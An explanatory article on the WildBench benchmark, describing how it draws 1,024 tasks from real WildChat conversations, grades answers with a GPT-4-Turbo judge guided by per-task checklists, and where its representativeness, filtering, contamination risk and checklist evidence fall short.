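# WildBench: grading language models on real user queries with pairwise judging and checklists

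## What WildBench is and why models grade other models

WildBench is a benchmark for large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It consists of 1,024 tasks that real people typed into a chatbot and a procedure in which a second language model grades the tested model's replies. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released a first version in March 2024 and a second, with the current 1,024 tasks, that May. Lin, Deng and colleagues described the design in *WildBench* (2024) that June and presented the work in 2025 at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

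A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks plus a rule for scoring a model's answers. MMLU, for example, consists of multiple-choice questions from dozens of academic subjects, and a model's score is the share it gets right.

Nearly all the published WildBench figures are now out of date. The judge is GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023 and 2024, and the paper's leaderboards run only to September 2024. Models are still used to grade other models, however. *FairJudge* (2026) calls this approach a practical paradigm for evaluation, and Stanford AIMS Lab's *WildBench* entry in a database of benchmark results covers 71 models.

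### Answers without an answer key

Marking is easy when a question has one right answer, because a program can compare the model's answer with the key. Writing such questions can be expensive. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of GPQA, a set of 500 expert-written multiple-choice questions, at over $120,000. Once the questions are written, though, marking the answers costs almost nothing.

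In one WildBench task, a user asked for an essay of more than 1,200 words on what the G20 summit does for the global economy, trade, development and the role of young people. The essay had to sound beautiful and poetic, use a lot of factual data and include some ancient Indian history. Many very different essays would satisfy that user, and nobody could write them all down in advance.

As a partial substitute, researchers could write one or a few reference answers and measure how closely the model's text resembled them. The older measures, BLEU and ROUGE, count overlapping words and phrases. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, consider them ineffective for open-ended questions. Newer measures use neural networks to compare meaning, but as Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, they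 still need a set of references wide enough to cover the valid answers. There is no prospect of such a set for the G20 essay.

Relying on exam scores instead of grading open-ended answers can miss improvements that users care about. Zheng and colleagues took LLaMA-7B, a Meta model that had only learned to continue text, and trained it further on about 3,000 good conversations. Its MMLU score barely moved, from 35.2 to 37.3, but its average grade on open-ended questions rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of ten. GPT-4 gave those grades, so the rise may partly reflect a style that GPT-4 favors, as the paper acknowledges. But people also strongly prefer models with this kind of training to the raw models they were built from.

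### From human voters to LLM judges

The obvious way to find out whether people like a model's answers is to ask them, and Chatbot Arena does this on a large scale. A visitor to this public website makes a request, such as one for a cover letter, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a study of how voters' standards have changed, lists the four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, counted about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024. In June 2026 the site, now called Arena, reported more than 82 million votes.

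To turn votes into a ranking, the site first used Elo ratings, which come from chess. An Elo rating is a number computed from wins and losses that predicts how often one player, or one model, will beat another. With ratings R_A and R_B, the predicted chance that A wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

If two models have equal ratings, voters should prefer each one 50 percent of the time, ties aside. In the WildBench paper's copy of the Arena ratings, GPT-4o has 1293 points and Llama-3-70B-Instruct has 1213. The 80-point gap means that voters should prefer GPT-4o about 61 percent of the time. Chiang and colleagues later replaced the Elo calculation with a Bradley–Terry model because it gives better statistical estimates. It uses the same S-shaped curve but fits all the votes together. People still called the results Elo ratings, and the WildBench paper does too.

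Voting is too slow for a developer who wants to know whether today's version of a model beats yesterday's. In early 2024 the whole site took in one to two thousand votes a day, spread over more than fifty models, and each model had about 8,000 votes on average. Lin and colleagues add that the site's data are not transparent, and that it is hard to compare models fairly when they don't all answer the same questions. Paid annotators can work from a fixed list of questions, but they are slower and more expensive than a model. According to the documentation of *AlpacaEval*, an automatic benchmark from 2023, a thousand human comparisons cost $300 and take about ten hours of an annotator's time, while GPT-4 did a thousand for $13.60 in 24 minutes.

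Researchers therefore prompt a language model, called an LLM judge, to grade the answers of other models. Zheng and colleagues give an example about the US Federal Reserve. Two models answered a multiple-choice question on what happens when the Fed buys bonds (the money supply grows), and were then asked to explain, with three examples, how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B repeated itself about the money supply. Vicuna-13B, a version of the same model with further training on conversations, wrote about interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, as the judge, preferred Vicuna's answer, calling it relevant and accurate.

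In the example that introduces the method, the judge sensibly preferred Vicuna's answer but praised it without catching a factual error. In that answer, mortgage rates rise when the Fed buys bonds, but such purchases normally push rates down.

Researchers were persuaded to use models as judges because, over many comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. Zheng and colleagues had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare answers from six models, and collected about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 agreed with a human on 85 percent of comparisons, and two humans agreed with each other on 81 percent. These figures leave out ties and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. When ties are included and those inconsistent verdicts are counted as ties, agreement falls to 66 percent for GPT-4 and 63 percent between humans, where guessing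 would give 33.

On data like AlpacaEval's human annotations, a judge could reach human levels of agreement without evaluating much of the answers' content. A GPT-4 judge matched the majority of annotators 69.2 percent of the time, and a single annotator matched the majority of the others 65.7 percent of the time, but a rule that always picks the longer answer reached 62.2 percent. The case for LLM judges in 2023 and 2024 therefore rested heavily on price and speed, with agreement high enough to make them seem a reasonable choice.

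In pairwise judging, the judge compares two answers to the same task and picks the better one, such as the second of two travel posts about Hawaii. In single-answer scoring, it grades one answer at a time, giving the first post 7 out of 10, for example. Zheng and colleagues note that single grades can miss small differences between good answers and tend to shift when the judge model changes. Pairwise verdicts are more stable, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so a leaderboard of 40 models would need 780 pairings.

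The usual way to avoid this is to compare every model with the same baseline model. AlpacaEval, for example, compares each new model with GPT-4 Turbo. Forty models then need only forty pairings, and each model's score is its win rate, the share of tasks on which the judge prefers its answer to the baseline's.

### The benchmarks WildBench answered

By the spring of 2024 three automatic benchmarks already worked along these lines, and WildBench is largely a reply to them.

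Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench with their study of LLM judges. They wrote its 80 questions by hand, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and roleplay. Each question has two turns. For example, one question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with A. GPT-4 grades the answer to each turn out of ten, and a model's score is the average of its 160 grades.

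AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, most of them short and simple. Lin and colleagues cite "What is the capital of Australia?" as an example and count more than 20 requests for recipes. Only 6 percent of the instructions involve coding, and 3 percent involve mathematics. In the documentation, AlpacaEval's developers recommend it for "simple instruction-following tasks" and warn against using it to decide whether to release a model.

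To build Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult queries, Li and colleagues started with 200,000 queries from Chatbot Arena. They had GPT-4-Turbo check each one for seven qualities, including specificity, complexity and technical accuracy, and discarded those with fewer than six. They then grouped the queries by topic, dropped topics with low average scores, and drew two queries from each of 250 topics to get 500. The judge compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4, once in each order, which costs about $20 per model. Lin and colleagues count over 57 percent of the tasks as coding and debugging, roughly as expected given that the filter favors precise technical problems. Arena-Hard is therefore a better guide to programmers' requests than to other users' requests.

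| Benchmark | Tasks | Origin of the tasks | Average query length (characters) | What the judge does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80, two turns each | Researchers wrote them | 202 | Grades single answers |
| AlpacaEval | 805 | Existing instruction datasets | 165 | Compares with one baseline |
| Arena-Hard | 500 | Chatbot Arena users | 406 | Compares with one baseline |
| WildBench | 1,024 | ChatGPT users, through WildChat | 979 | Grades single answers; compares with three baselines |

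Lin and colleagues measured the query lengths themselves. WildBench kept the LLM judge but changed most of the rest of the benchmark. Its tasks come from WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT models, and follow the same mix of requests. Every task has a checklist of 5 to 10 questions that the judge uses to evaluate an answer. WildBench also uses three baseline models instead of one, because Lin and colleagues thought that using only one made the results noisy and biased.

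### One task, from query to score

For the G20 essay task, WildBench stores the user's request with a checklist of questions, including whether the essay exceeds 1,200 words and whether it includes the ancient Indian references. The model under test writes the essay. For WB-Score, the single-answer metric, GPT-4-Turbo reads the request, checklist and essay, notes strengths and weaknesses, and grades the essay from 1 to 10. WildBench subtracts 5 from the grade and doubles the result, so a 7 would contribute 4 to the average.

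For the pairwise result, WB-Reward, the judge compares the same essay with one from each of three baselines: GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama-2-70B-chat, which were strong, middling and weak models that spring. On the scale in the code repository for the Allen Institute for AI's *WildBench*, "much better" scores 100 points, "slightly better" 50, a tie 0, "slightly worse" −50 and "much worse" −100. An essay slightly worse than GPT-4-Turbo's, slightly better than Haiku's and much better than Llama's scores −50, 50 and 100, or about 33 on average. The model's WB-Reward is the mean of these averages over all 1,024 tasks.

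### What a score invites the reader to believe

Suppose one model ends up with a WB-Reward of 30 and another with 10. Most readers will conclude that people who bring their harder everyday requests to a chatbot would be better served by the first. That conclusion depends on five premises, and the following sections test them in this order:

1. The tasks stand for what users ask. If the selection favours certain people or certain kinds of request, the score describes those.
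2. The checklist states what a good answer needs. Language models drafted the checklists, and a judge with a poor list in front of it may look for the wrong things.
3. The verdicts and their averaging preserve differences between answers. A great deal disappears when two long essays become one of five verdicts, and more when a thousand verdicts become one number.
4. The judge responds to quality and not to other features, such as an answer's length or its place in the prompt.
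5. The averages agree with people. Lin and colleagues checked this against Chatbot Arena ratings and found a close match, though a match could also arise if the judge and the voters shared a weakness for long answers.

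## How real conversations became 1,024 test tasks

Every WildBench task began as a message that somebody typed into one of two free chatbots, one using GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other GPT-4. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers ran both from April 2023 to the end of April 2024 on Hugging Face Spaces, a site where developers host demonstrations of machine-learning models. Visitors needed no account, but in return for free access they had to agree, and then confirm, that the researchers could collect and publish what they wrote.

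The researchers logged 2.7 million exchanges and joined them into 1,054,528 conversations by matching the text, browser details and IP addresses (the network addresses people connect from). They removed names, phone numbers and similar details, held back 14,743 conversations for WildBench, and published the rest as WildChat. WildChat's users connected from about 205,000 IP addresses, 22 percent of them in the United States, 16 percent in Russia and 10 percent in China. English accounts for 53 percent of the exchanges. In a sample of English conversations, the team classified 62 percent of the opening messages as requests for help with writing, including fiction, and 7 percent as being about code.

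### The filters, one by one

Lin and colleagues first removed queries shorter than 10 tokens or longer than 3,000. A token is the unit of text a language model processes, on average about three-quarters of an English word, so the limits are roughly 7 and 2,250 words. "What is the capital of Australia?" would be too short. They also removed conversations of more than five turns (a turn is one message and its reply), because long conversations tend to cover several topics. Finally, they removed non-English conversations, and toxic ones because the aim was to test ability, not content moderation.

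The next filter caught near-duplicates. A neural network called SentenceBERT turned each query into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One can picture each list as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The cosine similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the length of the arrow. If an embedding had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (5, 0) would have 15/25, or 0.6. Lin and colleagues discarded queries with a similarity above 0.9, a cutoff they chose by looking at examples. They then kept only the last conversation from each device, so even a frequent user could supply at most one task.

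GPT-4-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus rated the difficulty of the remaining tasks. Each model analyzed the knowledge and reasoning a task required, then rated it on a five-point scale from "very easy" to "very hard". The researchers removed a task only if all three models put it in the bottom two grades. They drew 1,500 tasks at random from the rest, keeping the mix of categories close to WildChat's. GPT-4-Turbo summarized what each user wanted, and human reviewers used the summaries to remove nonsensical tasks, leaving 1,024. Lin and colleagues do not report how many conversations each filter removed, so it is hard to judge how much the difficulty filter changed the sample.

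More than a fifth of the tasks include earlier conversation. In an example on the conference poster by Lin and colleagues, a user wants a spreadsheet formula that finds the last matching value in a sheet named Requisition. The chatbot's formula doesn't work, the user complains, the chatbot offers the same formula again, and the user asks for an alternative. The model under test receives this history and must answer the last message, so it has to recover from another model's mistakes. Prompts average 3,402 characters with such histories included, compared with 979 for the final query alone.

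### Task categories and the case of the small model that won

Lin and colleagues sorted the tasks into 12 categories and merged these into five groups, so that a leaderboard could show where a model is strong or weak. The creative group includes every task that fits nowhere else, such as proofreading a business letter. The table below shows scores from the September 2024 leaderboard for two models on which WildBench and AlpacaEval give conflicting results.

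| Group | Categories in it | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-8B-SimPO | Lead of the 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | Information seeking, advice seeking | 52.3 | 47.9 | 4.4 |
| Creative tasks | Creative writing, role playing, brainstorming, editing, others | 54.3 | 50.6 | 3.7 |
| Reasoning and planning | Reasoning, planning | 50.1 | 40.9 | 9.2 |
| Coding and debugging | Coding and debugging | 44.7 | 31.8 | 12.9 |
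| Math and data | Math, data analysis | 42.1 | 24.0 | 18.1 |

Llama-3-8B-SimPO is a version of Meta's smaller Llama 3 model that researchers trained further on pairs of better and worse answers. On AlpacaEval it beat Llama-3-70B, a model almost nine times as large, with a length-adjusted win rate of 44.7 percent to 34.4. On WildBench it lost, with a WB-Score of 53.9 to 60.4 in the paper's main results. Lin and colleagues think AlpacaEval underrated the larger model, partly because of how it prompts its judge and partly because of its choice of tasks. AlpacaEval includes very little coding and mathematics, where the small model is weakest.

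The scores by group can be used to test the second half of that explanation. (Scores on the September leaderboard are generally lower than in the paper's main results, so only gaps within the leaderboard are worth comparing.) The large model leads in all five groups, and the overall score is a weighted average of the group scores, so it would lead under any mix of tasks. If 6 percent of the tasks were coding and 3 percent mathematics, as in AlpacaEval, and the rest were in the information-seeking and creative groups, the large model would lead by about 5 points, compared with 10.8 on the full benchmark. Task mix could therefore explain why the gap narrows on AlpacaEval, but not why the small model won there.

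AlpacaEval's length adjustment doesn't explain the small model's lead either, since that model also led on unadjusted win rates, 40.5 percent to 33.2. The choice of baseline probably matters more. The two Llama models are 3.5 points apart when WildBench, like AlpacaEval, uses only GPT-4 Turbo as its baseline, but 13 points apart when the baseline is Claude 3 Haiku. The rest of the discrepancy may come from differences between tasks within a group. When both models can answer one of AlpacaEval's simple questions correctly, the judge has little to compare besides presentation.

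Arena-Hard ranks the two models in the same order as WildBench, 41.1 to 33.8. But Lin and colleagues list no Chatbot Arena rating for the SimPO model, so their comparison has no human votes to show which benchmark was right.

### Whose requests these are

Lin and colleagues describe WildBench's distribution of tasks as natural. It is natural in that real people typed them, but whether the tasks represent what chatbot users generally ask depends on who used WildChat.

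The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) warns on the WildChat website that the service attracted mainly developers and other people connected to the IT sector, and that anonymity may have encouraged conversations people would avoid on a site that required registration. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that other likely visitors were people with low incomes, people in countries that ban ChatGPT, and people who wanted to push the model into explicit content. The second suggestion fits the location data, since 30 percent of the IP addresses were in Russia, China or Hong Kong, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT. The same work still considers WildChat probably the best public dataset of its kind.

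*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between WildChat and a mainstream chatbot. Hicke and Tomlinson used GPT-4o-mini to label, by the same scheme, conversations from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024 and WildChat conversations from before September 2024. Among people active on ten days or fewer, programming made up 14.5 percent of conversations in WildChat and 5.1 percent in Copilot, and creative writing made up 21.6 and 3.5 percent. Travel was more common in Copilot, at 3.2 percent compared with 0.6 percent in WildChat. Overall, WildChat's mix of subjects and purposes was closest to that of Copilot's most active users. Hicke and Tomlinson caution that work derived from WildChat, of which they cite WildBench as an example, may not generalize to the average user.

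Copilot was attached to a search engine, which presumably drew in quick lookups, so the gap between WildChat users and chatbot users in general may be smaller than these numbers suggest. Still, WildBench's rule of one conversation per device doesn't remove that gap. The rule keeps a few heavy users from supplying most of the tasks, but even occasional WildChat users make the kinds of request that heavy users make elsewhere.

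A second comparison is with ChatGPT itself. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) classified 37,845 Australian conversations from WildChat. It used a scheme from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues), a study of ChatGPT's consumer product up to July 2025. About 61 percent of the Australian conversations were related to work, compared with 37 percent in OpenAI's global figures. Three-quarters asked the chatbot to produce something, such as a translation or code, compared with 40 percent globally, and 14 percent sought information or advice, compared with 42 percent globally.

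Ma and colleagues suggest that this may reflect a local pattern of use. But their samples from other countries make the dataset a more likely cause, at least for the share of work-related use. In WildChat that share was 41 percent for the United Kingdom, 51 for the United States, 53 for Canada and 84 for China, all above the global ChatGPT figure. OpenAI's data is also skewed, because it leaves out company accounts and the coding tool Codex. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) acknowledges that the data therefore probably underrepresents business and technical use.

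Topic shares are harder to compare because they depend heavily on the classifier. Coding makes up 7 percent of WildChat by Zhao and colleagues' count and about twice that by Hicke and Tomlinson's. The United Nations University summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts ChatGPT use at 29 percent practical guidance, 24 percent writing and 4.2 percent programming as of June 2025. Even allowing for differences in classification, writing's 62 percent share of WildChat is much larger than its 24 percent share of ChatGPT use.

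The first premise, that the tasks represent what users ask, therefore holds only for a narrower group of users. WildBench is a reasonable sample of the demanding tasks, many of them drafting and programming, that keen early users gave a chatbot in 2023 and early 2024. It is weaker evidence about people who mostly want advice, explanations or a quick fact.

### What the filters leave out

WildBench includes only English tasks, so it leaves out close to half of WildChat's exchanges and doesn't test how well models write in other languages. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people who mainly use a language other than English now make up over half of ChatGPT's active users, led by speakers of Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic.

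Removing toxic conversations also limits what WildBench can measure. Automatic classifiers flagged more than 10 percent of user messages in WildChat, mostly for sexual content. Without these conversations, a WildBench score is very little help in judging whether a model refuses the right requests, or how it handles requests that a cautious model might wrongly refuse, such as a novelist's violent scene.

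The difficulty filter keeps the mix of categories roughly the same but removes the easier requests within each one. Hicke and Tomlinson found that simple factual lookups made up 62 percent of Copilot conversations at the start of their study period and 49 percent at the end. WildBench's filters would probably remove many of these. A model that answers five-word questions with six paragraphs would irritate a lot of people, but this habit would hardly affect its WildBench score. Lin and colleagues had a sensible reason for the filter, because a task that every model handles well can't separate them. But the resulting ranking applies to hard requests, and a reader who mostly asks easy ones may find a different model more pleasant to use.

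Letting models decide what counts as hard could also bias the selection of tasks. GPT-4-Turbo was involved in almost every stage of WildBench. It powered some of the original conversations, rated the tasks, summarized them for the reviewers, helped draft the checklists, and serves as both a baseline and the judge. Under the unanimity rule, it could not remove a task that either Claude model found demanding, but it could keep one that both found easy. If it was best at recognizing difficulty in the kinds of problem that OpenAI trains its models to solve, the pool would lean toward those problems. Lin and colleagues report no test for this bias, which is separate from any tendency of GPT-4-Turbo to favor related models when it grades their answers.

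It is more plausible that all three models underrated the same tasks. They rated how hard each task looked without having to solve it, and language models in 2024 often failed at tasks that look trivial, such as counting the letters in a word or hitting an exact word count. If all three rated such a request as easy, it was removed, even though it might have separated good models from bad ones. The researchers could have had several models attempt each task and kept the tasks where the grades differed, but that would have made the selection depend even more on the judge.

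The people who wrote the requests were anonymous, so nobody can ask them follow-up questions. The G20 user wanted "some" ancient Indian history, for example, and we can't find out whether two references would be enough. Language models wrote that task's checklist by inferring what the user wanted, and human reviewers then looked it over. In the spreadsheet example, we only know that the first formula failed because the user came back and complained. When a new model proposes an alternative, nobody tries it in the Requisition sheet, so the judge has to decide from the text alone whether it would have worked.

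### Updates and leaks

In the WildBench paper, Lin and colleagues promised to update the benchmark regularly to reflect new kinds of request, and to keep evaluating models on unseen tasks. But the updates seem to have ended with version 2. Their code repository was still labeled "v2" in November 2025. In June 2026, the Hugging Face account WildEval, which the team also uses, listed no WildBench task set newer than May 2024. The old leaderboard, Ai2's *WildBench-V1-legacy*, displays a runtime error.

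A fixed sample of user requests quickly becomes outdated. In Hicke and Tomlinson's analysis, requests to generate text grew from 23 to 55 percent of WildChat conversations over a period that began in March 2023 and ended before September 2024. WildBench's tasks all date from before that period ended, so they don't reflect what people have learned to ask of chatbots since.

Public test tasks can end up in the training data of later models, which may then do well from memory, a problem known as contamination. Lin and colleagues arranged for the WildBench conversations to stay out of the public WildChat release, and they describe a reserved subset that is never published. But they also publish WildBench's own tasks on Hugging Face, along with about 62,500 model answers. That is almost exactly 1,024 answers for each of the 61 models on the September 2024 leaderboard, so the public answers appear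 to cover the whole benchmark. Keeping the tasks out of WildChat protects against developers who train on WildChat, but not against those who collect text from the web at large or download WildBench itself.

Training on WildChat is common enough to justify the precaution. For example, *WildChat-50m* (Feuer and Hegde, 2025) extended the dataset with answers from more than 50 models and built a training set from the result. Such training could help a model on WildBench even if it included none of the benchmark's tasks, because the requests come from the same pool of users. Some requests may be very similar to WildBench tasks, since WildBench kept only the last conversation from each device and a user's earlier attempts at the same request could be in the public data. Lin and colleagues describe a search for near-duplicates among the candidate tasks, but not between those tasks and the public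 release.

None of this proves that any model has trained on the tasks, and the paper reports no test for it. But it has been possible since May 2024, so the risk is greatest when comparing a newer model with one that predates the release. Comparing two versions of a model with the same training data is safer, because any advantage from leaked tasks would probably be similar for both.

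## The checklist written for each task

Each WildBench task has a checklist of 5 to 10 questions, which stays the same for every model that attempts the task. Without it, the judge would have to set its own standard for each answer, and that standard might change from one answer to the next. Lin and colleagues note that even people find picking the better of two answers subjective and ambiguous.

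The researchers generated checklist questions with both GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus and combined the two sets. They used two models to guard against bias, since a language model tends to rate its own answers higher and might write a checklist that favors them. Human reviewers then checked that the questions were clear, interpretable and relevant.

The 1,024 lists contain somewhere between 5,000 and 10,000 questions, and Lin and colleagues do not report how many the reviewers rewrote or struck out, so it is hard to know how much this review achieved. Their criteria also leave a gap, because a reviewer who checks each question for relevance will catch a bad one but can easily overlook that a necessary question is missing.

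### The G20 checklist

Lin and colleagues print six of the questions for the G20 essay. Shortened, they are:

- Does the essay have more than 1,200 words?
- Is the language beautiful and poetic, with an extensive vocabulary?
- Does it include a lot of factual and empirical data on the summit's effects?
- Does it refer to the role of young people?
- Does it include ancient Indian history?
- Is it structured clearly and logically?

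Anyone can answer the first question by counting the words, but WildBench's judge receives only the text of the essay and no word count. Models of that period counted words badly, so an essay of 1,150 words could well pass.

Read literally, the question about data is only about whether the essay includes any, so an essay full of invented trade figures would pass. To check whether the figures are accurate, the judge has to recall the real ones, because WildBench gives it no sources. The judge also needs outside knowledge for the Indian history, since it can see that the essay mentions an emperor but not whether he did what the essay claims. The question about young people is easier because the judge only has to find the passage.

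Two careful readers could disagree about whether the language is beautiful and poetic, since that is a matter of taste. The question also combines two demands, so it has no clear answer for an essay that is beautiful but plainly worded. Whether the structure is clear is also partly a matter of taste. The user never asked for clear structure, but the models added a question about it as a reasonable guess at what most readers of an essay want.

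The other five questions restate the request. They should keep the judge from missing a requirement, which is a real risk when a request has so many, but they give it little help in deciding which of two poetic essays is better. The checklist for the spreadsheet task has the same weakness, since one of its questions is whether the new formula correctly finds the last matching value, as the user needs.

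### Guiding a verdict or adding up answers

WildBench's judge reads the checklist, writes an analysis and then gives one overall verdict or grade. No formula connects the questions to the result. In several other systems the judge answers every question with yes or no, and the score is the share of yes answers:

score = (number of yes answers) / (number of questions)

*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) describes two early checklist methods. InFoBench's developers wrote questions by hand for 500 instructions, and CheckEval's developers split broad criteria such as fluency into smaller yes/no questions. *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (2025) describes TICK, in which a model writes the questions from the instruction, and RocketEval, which can also weight some questions more than others.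 *AutoChecklist* (2026) gathers such methods into a software library, with five approaches to writing checklists and three to scoring them.

A judge that uses the checklist as guidance can pick a different winner from one that adds up the answers. Suppose two models write the G20 essay. Essay A has 1,260 words and barely meets every item on the checklist: the verse is strained, one sentence covers ancient India, and the most striking statistic is invented. Essay B is graceful and accurate and covers every topic, but at 1,140 words it is 60 words short. A judge that answers the six questions literally and adds up the results gives A six out of six and B five out of six, so A wins. A judge that uses the checklist as guidance can decide that the invented statistic is worse than the missing words and choose B.

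Most readers would probably side with the second judge, but a student whose teacher rejects anything under 1,200 words would not. A judge that is free to weigh one fault against another can also excuse a fault that it shouldn't. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a test of judges that use such lists, reports errors of both kinds. In one case, a programmer needed a complete replacement for a function that places planets in a game. The judge noted that one answer failed this requirement because it supplied only a patch, but chose it anyway for its better explanation. In another, the task called for a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback. One answer was a screenplay with a fictional player. The other named a real player, but it had a college setting and wasn't a screenplay. The judge observed that both had failed an essential requirement, then picked the first because it met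 four of the five items.

Weighting the questions can make adding up the checklist answers less crude. In *RocketEval*, Wei, Wen and colleagues (2025) give the example of a seven-question checklist for an engineering problem about a pressurized cylinder. After they fitted the weights to existing grades, the question about the main stress calculation counted for 0.296 of the total and the one about the cylinder's inner radius for 0.069, compared with 0.143 each under equal weights. But fitting weights requires trusted grades for the task, which a new benchmark doesn't have.

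The judge prompt in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) requires a yes or no for every question and then a single grade from 1 to 5, where 4 means the answer meets most of the criteria and 5 means it meets them all. The judge therefore has some discretion, but less than in WildBench.

Both kinds of checklist differ from a general rubric, which applies the same criteria, such as helpfulness and accuracy, to every task. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call a criterion atomic if it needs only a yes or no, and a judgment holistic if it covers the whole answer. By these definitions, WildBench combines mostly atomic questions with a holistic verdict.

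A checklist also differs from a reference answer because it doesn't penalize a good essay for taking an unexpected approach. The difference is smaller when a task has a right answer. Wei and colleagues show GPT-4o a reference response and tell it to put key values into the questions, so one question about the cylinder is whether the response gives a radial stress of −5 MPa. Including the value helps a weak judge a great deal if it is right, but misleads the judge if it is wrong.

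### What the checklists added to WildBench

Lin and colleagues tested their checklists by removing them from the judge's prompt. The correlation between the models' WB-Scores and their Chatbot Arena ratings fell from 0.925 to 0.905, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

This is a small improvement, and the paper's own figures make it hard to interpret. The deletion test gives 0.925 with checklists, but the main results table gives 0.940 for what appears to be the same quantity, the correlation between WB-Score and Arena ratings across all the models compared. The main table does contain a 0.925, but as the figure for Arena-Hard. Lin and colleagues don't explain the 0.015 difference, which is nearly as large as the 0.020 improvement attributed to the checklists. They may have used other models or an earlier set of grades for the deletion test.

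The main table's correlations are also based on only 14 models. If the deletion test used the same number, a standard 95 percent interval around 0.925 would run from about 0.77 to 0.98. The difference between two correlations is less uncertain when both come from the same models, because a model that departs from the trend in one will usually depart from it in the other. But the paper gives no interval for the difference, so the result only suggests that checklists help.

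The checklists might help more than this weak evidence suggests. Each model's score averages about a thousand grades, which cancels out many random errors before the correlation is computed. A checklist could therefore correct a lot of individual grades and barely change the ranking. Pairwise judging lacks even this evidence, because Lin and colleagues report no such test for WB-Reward, although its prompt includes the same checklists.

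### Independent tests

Furuhashi and colleagues looked at individual verdicts. They had GPT-4o write checklists in six ways, for example with more questions, with fewer, or with a round of self-criticism and revision. The judges were GPT-4o and seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). They compared 885 pairs of answers for which people had already marked the better one, and graded 250 single answers that three experts had rated from 1 to 5. Each judge repeated every evaluation ten times, seeing each pair five times in each order. With a checklist, the judge first answered each question and then gave an overall verdict, which is closer to WildBench's approach than adding up the answers to the questions would be.

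In pairwise judging, using no checklist was the worst of the seven settings for six of the eight judges. If the settings made no difference, it would come last for only about one of the eight judges, so this is decent evidence that checklists help with comparisons. GPT-4o, the strongest judge in the test, was one of the two exceptions. It did worst with the checklists that had gone through self-criticism, and better with no checklist at all.

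The results for single answers were less encouraging. For all eight judges, both the best and the worst settings used some kind of checklist, but chance alone could easily produce that pattern because six of the seven settings used one. Furuhashi and colleagues also tried using a checklist only when a judge's repeated verdicts disagreed. This made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and list type in pairwise judging, and in none for single answers. WildBench's only published evidence for its checklists concerns single-answer grading, where Furuhashi and colleagues found weaker support for them.

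For GPT-4o, the best lists in both parts were those written with the possible answers in mind. Such a list might include whether the response gives Mount Everest's height as 8,849 meters, not just whether the height is correct. Because GPT-4o is closely related to WildBench's judge, GPT-4-Turbo, questions with specific content might have helped that judge more than the restatements in the G20 list.

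Wei and colleagues worked with WildBench's tasks, hoping to replace its expensive judge with a small, cheap one. They first put WildBench's own checklist questions to several models. The smallest, Qwen2-1.5B, with 1.5 billion parameters, contradicted itself on more than half of the questions when it answered each one three times. Models also often answered a question differently depending on whether the researchers had filled in all the earlier answers as yes or as no.

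RocketEval avoids both problems by asking the judge each question separately and using its confidence instead of a yes or no. If the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, that question scores 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. The answer's score is the average over all questions. Wei and colleagues ranked 12 models this way and compared the result with Chatbot Arena's ranking on hard English prompts. The table shows the rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical.

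| Judge | One grade, WildBench's template | Six fixed questions for all tasks | Questions for each task, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.956 | 0.958 | 0.986 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.923 | 0.972 | 0.979 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.909 | 0.804 | 0.895 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.895 | 0.678 | 0.874 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.818 | 0.867 | 0.965 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.517 | 0.727 | 0.923 |

GPT-4o reached 0.979 with WildBench's template, which two of these small judges matched or exceeded. Questions written for each task beat the six fixed questions with every judge in the table, which supports WildBench's decision to write a checklist for each task. The comparison between one grade and averaged answers is harder to interpret. Two judges did slightly worse with averaging, and Wei and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite the checklists, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from averaging and how much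 from better questions.

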